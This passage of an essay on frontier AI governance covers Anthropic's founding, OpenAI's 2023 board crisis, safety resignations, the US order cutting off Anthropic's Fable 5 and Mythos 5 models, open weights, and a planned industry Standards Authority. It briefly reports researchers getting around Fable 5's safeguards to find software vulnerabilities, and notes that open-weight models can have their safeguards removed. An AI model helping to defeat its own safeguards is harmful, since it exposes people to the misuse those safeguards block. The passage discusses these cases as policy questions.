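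China responded with restrictions rather than better terms. In January 2026 its commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. Press reports in March said the authorities had stopped two of the founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

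Delaware could respond to Tesla only by making its own law more attractive, but China could restrict the Chinese founders' travel and treat software they had built there as Chinese technology. It had this power because their company had moved after becoming successful. Other Chinese founders may decide to start abroad, before there is any technology for the government to claim.

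## AI staff who leave and AI models that can be copied

China reportedly kept two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. An AI company cannot stop its employees from leaving, and it has even less control over a model once people have downloaded its weights.

### The departure that founded Anthropic

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, left with him, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. According to Drew, a reporter at The Information, the Amodeis disagreed with OpenAI about how to run an AI company given the speed of progress and the possible risks. The group could not take OpenAI's models, but some of them had helped build GPT-3, then the most powerful language model, and knew how to build another.

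As OpenAI employees, the founders carried out the company's decisions and, like everyone else, could be harmed by bad ones. They left because they wanted more caution, as a protected party might. Once they had their own company, with investors and competitors, they were a bound party.

People who think Anthropic raised standards point mainly to its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies also added classifiers like Anthropic's, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have published such frameworks, and says the frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's code of practice.

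The order of events supports this account, but Anthropic was not the only influence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks, though the idea came partly from Anthropic. The practices that lasted were also the cheaper ones. Anthropic said it had introduced its stronger safeguards against biological weapons at reasonable cost. Its most expensive promise, to pause if safeguards weren't ready, lasted less than two and a half years.

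The opposing view is that Anthropic's founders added a competitor to a race they thought dangerous. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, enmity between the teams would have to fall by one-third to offset adding a third team. Anthropic has also grown from a small company trying to influence the leaders into one that investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Mythos 5 model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

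Founders had used the same reasoning before. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that he had wanted OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015, to be a "counterpoint" to Google. He later left and started xAI, and the judge remarked that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described (Wang 2026, in *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Each founder could argue that one more careful company would improve the field, but each new company also added a competitor.

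Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. It had a working chatbot in 2022 but held it back, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November set off the commercial race. Anthropic therefore did little to start the race, but it has since sped it up considerably. It has also increased transparency, and the evidence doesn't show which effect matters more.

### How a staff letter overturned OpenAI's board

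On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit, which controlled the business, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024).

On Sunday Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, promised to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the board was at first ready to test whether the staff would really leave. Altman was back by 21 November, with a new board.

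In Clark and colleagues' game, a threat to leave works when the person has a good alternative and the other side can't do without them. Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's staff a good alternative, because they could move together to a company with plenty of money and computing power. OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. The directors seem to have misjudged this. Gizmodo reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had pushed for the dismissal, expected employees to be indifferent.

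The OpenAI board's duty was to hold the company to its mission of benefiting humanity, so it was meant to protect the public, which could not threaten to leave. The employees were closer to the party it was meant to restrain, because they worked for the company. Many also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

OpenAI's staff may still have been right to criticize the directors. Their letter accused the board of damaging the company's mission, and Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific safety disagreement (Fortune, 2023). A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

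Later events were less reassuring. In the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a former safety employee, Rosie Campbell, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). By the end of 2024 OpenAI had dissolved her team, which prepared for risks from very advanced AI, and another team that worked on keeping such systems under human control. Any later board also knew that staff and Microsoft together could reverse a dismissal within five days. In 2025 state attorneys general, who did not depend on the company's staff, obtained stronger safety powers for OpenAI's non-profit.

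No one had to move to Microsoft, so there were no departures to reverse after the threat. The crisis also briefly created a chance to reverse the 2020 split, because OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger that could have put Amodei in charge of both. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was at first excited about the merger. The talks failed, and by 2026 the two companies were competing to sell shares to the public.

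### Resignations and new labs

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) listed three other safety-minded researchers who had left or lost their jobs that year. Leike said that safety had come second to products and soon joined Anthropic. Sutskever co-founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence.

One resignation from that period clearly improved conditions for the people who stayed. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he resigned. After journalists reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the promise. His exit made it easier for others to speak, although it also took public embarrassment to get the terms changed.

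Other departures had little to do with safety rules. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September 2024 on the same day as two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph. Altman said that each had decided independently and on good terms, according to Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab with Zoph and others. In January 2026 Zoph and some colleagues returned to OpenAI, but the new lab continued without them.

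In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the world was in peril. Another Anthropic researcher resigned over safety that September. Both were acting more for the public than for themselves as employees. Most safety employees who objected kept their jobs and spoke up. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,324 employees of frontier labs had signed by early August. After the events of 2023, an employer would know how much power so many signatures could represent, even without a threat to leave.

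Anthropic announced its six-week pause in November. The letter, the resignations, the attack on Hugging Face and the company's own tests could all have contributed, but no public evidence shows how much each did. A single resignation probably has little direct influence on a company that can hire a replacement. It matters more when it gives outsiders information, as Kokotajlo's did.

### When the supplier can switch off the model

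Employees who resign have to leave the model behind, but a customer who has downloaded an open-weight model has a copy that the developer can't monitor or turn off. Customers can't download most of 2026's strongest models, so they depend on the developer's servers to use them.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a few cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was a letter to one company, requiring a licence for any export of the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its older ones available.

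The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this too minor a flaw to justify withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. One of these models was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that the order did not affect.

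Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and to provide staff to help test them. The order did change Anthropic's conduct, though it's debatable whether the change was worth the disruption.

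Customers abroad had no vote on the shutdown and no notice of it. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes a British member of parliament, Al Carns, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. They were among the people the shutdown was protecting, since they used a product whose safeguards were in question. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would have been unaffected.

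As a rough calculation of what a copy is worth as insurance, suppose a European company spends $1 million a year on an AI service and would lose $900,000 if it went without it for those 18 days. eWeek's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* cites an executive's estimate that European cloud services can cost up to 40 per cent more. At that maximum, the company would pay an extra $400,000 a year, which makes sense only if it expects such a shutdown at least every two and a quarter years. Keeping a downloaded model in reserve might cost $50,000 a year and avoid two-thirds of the loss, which is worthwhile even if a shutdown happens only once in 12 years. Many customers could therefore benefit from keeping a copy even if they never switch to it.

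### The push for "sovereign AI"

Governments that seek "sovereign AI" want control over the models, computers and data their countries rely on. The idea was popular before June. In April the Canadian company Cohere announced a partnership with Germany's Aleph Alpha (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*). On 3 June the European Commission proposed laws to build up Europe's chip and cloud industries and triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

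The restriction made the case more urgent. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for Europe to have enough computing power to develop its own alternatives. Days later, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a conference in Paris that sovereignty meant being able to act when rules changed overnight (Davies (2026), in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, urged governments to stop renting AI, though his company would benefit because it sells models that customers run themselves (Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*).

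There is little sign that fear of losing European customers made Washington lift the restriction. Europe had no quick way to leave American suppliers. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and France's Mistral, the EU's strongest developer, trails the American companies. A supplier can't switch off a model that has been downloaded, but running the model still takes chips, and most of the best ones come from American companies. The US government could also cite Anthropic's new classifier as a reason for lifting the restriction.

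Talk of leaving may have helped with later access to American models. After the G7 summit in June, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said he expected progress on opening these models to other countries, and reports described a "trusted partner" programme, according to the G7 Research Group. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the University of Oxford, suggested that Europe would do better to build smaller, cheaper models and form alliances than to try to match American spending.

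### The letter for open weights

In July, reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models prompted American companies to defend open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains a letter dated 24 July that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that open models strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their data. They add that relying on a few closed suppliers creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

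Many signatories of the open-weights letter stand to gain from open models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and other signatories sell cloud services for them. OpenAI and Google, which do sell closed frontier models, signed later.

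Anthropic was the best-known company that refused. Critics said it was protecting its business, according to The Next Web. In a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, Amodei denied ever wanting a ban. He said a ban would do little against criminals, because they are seldom legitimate American businesses. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and agreed that they strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he objected to the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years.

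### Copies that nobody can recall

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of its weights once it has released them. This is the biggest difference from the Fable 5 case. If researchers had found the same bypass in an open-weight model, the developer could not have withdrawn the copies, even if ordered to, and a better classifier would have prevented misuse only by people who chose to install it. As Ball pointed out, anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards.

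The people and organizations that download a model include both those that rules protect and those that rules bind. A hospital that downloads a model to get a reliable service is protecting itself and its patients. Someone who downloads it because the developer's servers would refuse their request is escaping a rule that binds them. The developer usually can't tell the two kinds of user apart.

Suppose a million people download a model and each gains $1,000 from it, a total of $1 billion. Ten of them intend to cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is also $1 billion. If each had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance, the total benefit of releasing the model would clearly outweigh the expected harm. Even then, the people who might be hurt would not be the ones who gain, and many of them would never have chosen to use the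 model. At the original odds, if the developer instead kept the model on its servers and stopped nine of the ten, the expected harm would fall to $100 million, but some of the benefit would be lost too.

Closed developers also lose customers to open models when their safeguards are too strict, which gives them a reason to loosen the safeguards. Anthropic says many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. It still tightened them in June, but under government pressure.

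Competition from open models has visibly influenced one closed developer, OpenAI. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness. That August, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019. This gave customers more choice, but it isn't evidence that closed models became safer.

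### How far behind the copies are

A closed developer's rules can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation only until open models catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in the subject, wrote that Chinese developers can get within a few months of the frontier by training on American models' outputs.

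An average across general tests may hide larger gaps in particular abilities. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, but Anthropic still considers Mythos 5's hacking abilities unique. If dangerous biological abilities spread as fast as general ones, however, keeping the models that have them on a company's servers would leave only months to build defences, which Amodei expects to take years.

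Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it while another downloads it repeatedly for testing. By July 2026 American businesses were openly resisting a ban on Chinese models, and the head of AI at the coding company Replit told Fortune (2026) that it would set an awful precedent. Most businesses that adopt these models want lower prices and more control. They escape their old supplier's terms but take on the new developer's choices, and some users have found that Chinese models favour the Chinese government's views on history and politics.

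Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a dangerous one can only be stopped before its release. Amodei has called for compulsory tests and wants them to cover open models as well as closed ones. He accepts that the tests would have to be global and would need China's agreement, because otherwise a developer anywhere could publish an untested model for everyone to copy.

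## Competing standards bodies for frontier AI

If governments made tests compulsory, as Amodei wants, somebody would still have to write the tests and decide what counts as a pass. By late 2026 several organisations were writing standards for advanced AI, though most could only recommend them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body of their own.

### Who writes the standards now

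ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets electrical standards, have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its members include the national standards institutes of the United States and China. Besides ISO/IEC 42001, the *AI Governance Handbook* lists two standards from 2025, ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing an AI system's effects on people and ISO/IEC 42006 on the bodies that audit companies. All three concern how organisations work. A developer could be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a model that helps someone make a weapon, because the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

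In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write technical standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to use them, but once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission makes the final decision and can refuse to list a standard it finds too weak.

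For general-purpose models, the EU relies on its code of practice. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker presents the code as a step towards a global standard and expects the EU to enforce it gradually, because companies need time to change their practices.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It tests models whose developers agree to submit them, as does Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither can order a developer to take a test or hold back a model. When the US government forced a model off the market in the Fable 5 case, it used export controls.

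Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes recommended practices and helps members share information about threats, but it doesn't audit members or punish them.

Standards bodies have more influence when a powerful institution adopts their work. A voluntary test, for example, becomes hard to avoid once a defence ministry refuses to buy models that haven't passed it. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), a law firm's briefing, finds that American expectations for AI are becoming firmer through agencies, government purchasing, standards and state law while Congress debates.

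### From a federal regulator to a private one

In June 2026 Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a federally supervised, industry-funded regulator called a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). The next month Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an American body that would test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. He wanted industry to provide most of the funding so that the body could hire top engineers and afford the computing power for large tests.

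The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began discussing the idea privately before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later.

Other companies objected. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Cohere's Aidan Gomez accused the large American developers of forming a cartel.

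The White House had considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and had drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to the fullest account, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays that the draft lacked support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

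*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 24 September 2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

According to 李, the Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary safety promises. The working group had not decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add their own. Nobody had settled how the two would divide the work.

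The group was also considering people to run it but had not yet approached all of them. Candidates included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who led science policy in the Biden White House. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. Both are respected researchers, but METR used OpenAI's computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. People who understand frontier models well enough to judge them often have ties to a company that builds them.

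### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had opposed the federal regulator. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding".

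The Accord is not legally enforceable, though it leaves room for later laws or regulations. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* quotes Musk describing the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies marking only their own. Amodei told reporters it was only a start. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the Accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

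The signatories had to give up little to agree. Companies that disagreed about almost everything else could all sign a page because it committed them to layers of control they could largely design themselves. The day before, OpenAI had announced that it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because internal tests found that it did not meet safety standards. OpenAI made that decision without the Accord, which would not have required it.

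### What makes FINRA hard to leave

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for American brokers, inspects their businesses, and can fine, suspend or expel those who break the rules. Federal law requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only general one. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses the right to do most of its business.

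FINRA also answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes, can change the rules itself, and hears appeals from members FINRA has punished. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use government power without supervision.

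From the mid-1960s until Congress ended the option in 1983, a brokerage firm could stay out of FINRA's predecessor, a private regulator, and have the SEC supervise it directly. Even then, a firm could not escape regulation by refusing to join.

Google cites another precedent, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets rules for power grids. Its standards were voluntary for decades. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that power companies had violated the standards. In 2005 Congress made compliance mandatory and put a federal agency in charge of oversight. Voluntary rules had not been enough, even though the companies had good reasons to keep the grid running.

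Google's list also includes the American Medical Association, a poor example because doctors don't have to join it and state boards decide who may practise.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Government supervisor | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public | SEC | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| FARO (Google's proposal) | Developers of frontier models | A federal department | Binding rules, but no penalties named |
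| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | None | Undecided |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | None | None |

Like FINRA, the Standards Authority is funded by industry and has private staff. But it lacks compulsory membership, which stops brokers from leaving when FINRA is strict, and SEC oversight, which stops FINRA from simply serving the brokers.

### What five companies want

The companies' public proposals differ most over whether anyone should be able to stop a release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares statements by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The table combines its findings with the text of Google's paper.

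| Company | Who tests | Who may block a release | Who assesses developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new government agency, plus outside assessors | The agency, if the risk of catastrophe is significant | Independent assessors, with random assignment among the safeguards |
| OpenAI | CAISI, with more resources | Not addressed | Independent auditors |
| Google | Developers, who attest to the FARO that they followed their own framework | No discretionary government power to block | Established audit firms that developers hire |
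| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testers, as part of licensing | A new regulator, by refusing a licence | Tied to the licensing scheme |
| Meta | The government gets partly trained models and technical staff | Nobody | No outside audits mentioned |

Anthropic's proposal goes furthest. Its June version would have let developers choose their own evaluator, so the random assignment that Pielemeier and colleagues list is important. Random assignment would bring the plan closer to the Gujarat audit experiment, in which assigned auditors filed far fewer false reports. Anthropic would also require developers to report stolen model weights within 15 days.

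Google's audits would at first check whether a developer had followed its own published framework, and only later whether it met common standards. The developer could respond to the findings and propose corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Giving developers a chance to fix problems and keeping security flaws secret are both useful. But users and rival developers would see less of the results, so an auditor's reputation would depend mainly on how well the FARO checked its work.

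OpenAI wants every state to require a published safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. It sees state laws as a step toward a national standard and would leave national-security reviews to the federal government. Microsoft's licensing plan dates from 2023, before most of the events that shaped the other proposals, so the company might ask for something different now.

Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Giving the government a partly trained model would let officials prepare for its abilities, for instance by warning banks about new ways to attack their software. Early access would not let them stop a release if they found the model too dangerous.

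All five proposals fit their authors' interests to some extent. A company that already spends heavily on safety loses less if everyone must do the same, and a company trying to catch up has more to lose from a delay. But commercial interest alone does not easily explain why Anthropic asked for an agency that could block its own products.

### Refusing, leaving and founding a laxer rival

The reported plan would not require developers to join the Standards Authority. The Authority's power over those that stayed out would depend on customers, insurers and governments insisting on its approval. If a developer made a profit of $2 billion a year and following the new standards cost it $200 million a year, it would save money by refusing to join as long as buyers who insist on approval accounted for less than 10 per cent of its profit. By contrast, a broker that refused to join FINRA would lose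 nearly all of its business.

A rival body could weaken the Standards Authority even if many buyers cared about approval. Suppose buyers who want some form of approval account for $400 million of the same developer's profit. Joining the Standards Authority leaves the developer with $1.8 billion in profit. A laxer body's requirements cost only $50 million a year to meet, but not all of those buyers recognise it. The developer earns more with the laxer body if more than 62.5 per cent of them accept its approval. If meeting the laxer requirements costs almost nothing, the threshold falls to about half.

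The White House Accord could serve as a rival to the Standards Authority. A company that dislikes the Authority can tell customers that it has signed an agreement with the president and submits to board oversight and outside evaluators. A hospital manager may struggle to tell how that differs from meeting the Authority's rules, so a company's threat to leave is unlikely to raise standards unless buyers can compare the two.

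The founders would have more influence over the Standards Authority than anyone else. If three companies paid equal shares, losing one would cost it a third of its income, and it could no longer claim to represent frontier developers as a whole. In Clark and colleagues' game, an organisation gives way to members when it needs them and they have somewhere else to go, and both conditions would hold here. People who might be harmed by a pathogen or a cyberattack pay no fees and are not members, so they cannot put pressure on it by leaving. The right to leave would therefore make the Standards Authority answer mainly to the companies it restrains.

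The founders might still bind one another in useful ways. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence about all of them, and in the earlier example of five competitors it would have that evidence only a third of the time. If common audits raised the chance of strong evidence from 80 to 95 per cent for both Google and OpenAI, Anthropic would have strong evidence about all five 46 per cent of the time. If all five accepted the audits, this would rise to 77 per cent, so much of the benefit depends on companies that have not joined.

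In a regulatory market, a government sets minimum standards and licenses private regulators. Under the reported plan, the Standards Authority would set the minimum and certify auditors itself. State laws could provide some of the missing government oversight. Illinois already requires annual independent audits of frontier models, and California must set criteria for designating verification organisations by 2028. If those states accepted auditors certified by the Standards Authority, its rules would gain legal force, and the states could withdraw their acceptance if the rules were too weak. The states would then act as public supervisors of the Standards Authority, though with less power than the SEC.

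Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. According to 李, someone involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution without solving the underlying problem. The Standards Authority shares three founders and much of its purpose with the older Forum, so it will need real testing or enforcement powers to do more than duplicate the Forum.

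### Could the founders use it against smaller rivals?

Under the reported plan, the Standards Authority would write the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models. Its founders could set the threshold low enough to burden smaller rivals, or set it to exclude a dangerous model from a company they would rather not confront. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round of evaluation but could come under the standards if their models became capable enough.

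Fixed testing costs could also favour the founders. Suppose each new model needs $10 million of tests and a developer releases four a year. The $40 million annual bill is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $200 million. If the two companies shared the $80 million total in proportion to revenue, each would pay about 0.4 per cent, and the smaller one's bill would fall to about $800,000. FINRA already charges its members partly by income. Small developers can also build dangerous models, so sharing the cost is safer than exempting them.

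In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026), Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them while also controlling how fast the technology advances. His main precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the SEC recognised three agencies whose ratings it would accept and published no criteria for others to qualify. Borrowers paid these agencies, which later gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

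The SEC recognised four more agencies over the next 25 years, but mergers brought the number back to three. More competitors might not have fixed the ratings. Becker and Milbourn found that ratings became less informative as Fitch grew, although a later study disputed this. Gomez's example supports public criteria for joining more strongly than open competition, and it also supports changing who pays.

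Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere's models compete with those of the Standards Authority's founders, and Cohere could gain from rules that slow the founders but not itself. His second example is the exemption from competition law that European carmakers obtained in 1985. They argued that modern cars were too complex and dangerous for manufacturers to give up control over who sold and serviced them. The argument had some truth in it, as frontier developers' arguments do today, but the exemption also protected the carmakers' own dealers.

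### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, and it distinguishes between setting a safety standard and agreeing to slow down. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp discusses both in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026). He thinks a bare agreement among developers to restrain innovation is unlikely to survive an antitrust challenge, because profit-seeking competitors can't be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation. In the 1960s the US government sued the big carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to cut exhaust pollution, and the case was settled in 1969. A joint promise by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause would carry a similar risk, even if their reasons were better. Anthropic avoided this risk when it announced its six-week pause because it acted alone.

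A properly run standards body has a much stronger defence under antitrust law. About 600 private standards organisations operate in the United States, and courts usually defer to their experts. The leading case that Hovenkamp cites is *Eliason*, in which a manufacturer of commercial refrigerators challenged standards that had excluded its design. The court ruled for the standards body, holding that a challenger had to show either that the body had treated it worse than its competitors or that the whole scheme was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

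Companies that manipulate a standards body's process can lose in court. In the 1980s, steel companies wanted to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of an influential American building code, so they packed the annual meeting of the association that wrote it with 230 recruits. The proposal to allow plastic pipe failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube* (1988) that antitrust law applied to this conduct. The association later accepted plastic pipe, which is now common.

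In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after members helped a company discredit a rival's boiler safety device. A Standards Authority would face the same risk of liability if an employee of one of its founders wrote a misleading judgement about a competitor's model. Open membership, published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk and answer part of Gomez's complaint.

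The companies cannot be sure exactly how far antitrust law lets them collaborate. The Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors. According to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, it did so partly because the guidelines used outdated methods and failed to deal with technologies such as AI. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for public comment on new guidance. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry as timely.

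Government supervision would reduce the developers' antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had direct power over them. The developers therefore gave up some legal protection when they went ahead without the government. An act of Congress could restore that protection and make membership compulsory.

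Some people, including Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, think no new body is needed because existing law can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp replies that such enforcement comes after the harm, and that the United States would hardly need so many bodies to set standards in advance if enforcement were enough. Acting afterwards would be much too late for a model that could help start a pandemic.

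### Governments choose their forums too

States also prefer forums in which they have influence. In 2023 the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at the Bletchley Park summit in England. At the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration but the United States refused. That September an American official told the UN Security Council that his country rejected centralised global control of AI.

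China has put more weight on the United Nations, where it has many allies among developing countries. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A month earlier, China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has a commission on AI whose members include Cohere's chief executive, according to the ITU's *Commissioner — Aidan Gomez*. Companies, like states, can seek seats in more than one forum.

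Unlike the UN, the United States can offer its allies access to powerful American models, through the "trusted partner" programme reported after June's G7 summit. If access depended on following common safety standards, those standards would gain a network effect, because a country that abandoned them would lose access to the models. But China, the second-largest AI power, is not in the G7 and would have no reason to follow them.

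Stan reports that on 22 September the EU and 21 countries jointly asked for frontier AI to come under international supervision. The next day, Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and called for both national and international standards. OpenAI has also asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. The company could thus support a UN discussion, an American-led standard and a private body within a month. These can complement one another, but a company that supports several forums can also wait to see which is least demanding.

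Countries with little AI industry have fewer options. Görgen writes that governments of the Global South are watching rather than taking part. Eswatini, in southern Africa, has opened an AI standards centre partly to rely less on outside assessments, as Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Such a centre can test whether a chatbot works in local languages or treats local customers fairly. It probably can't afford to test whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen, and it has no power over the company that built the model.

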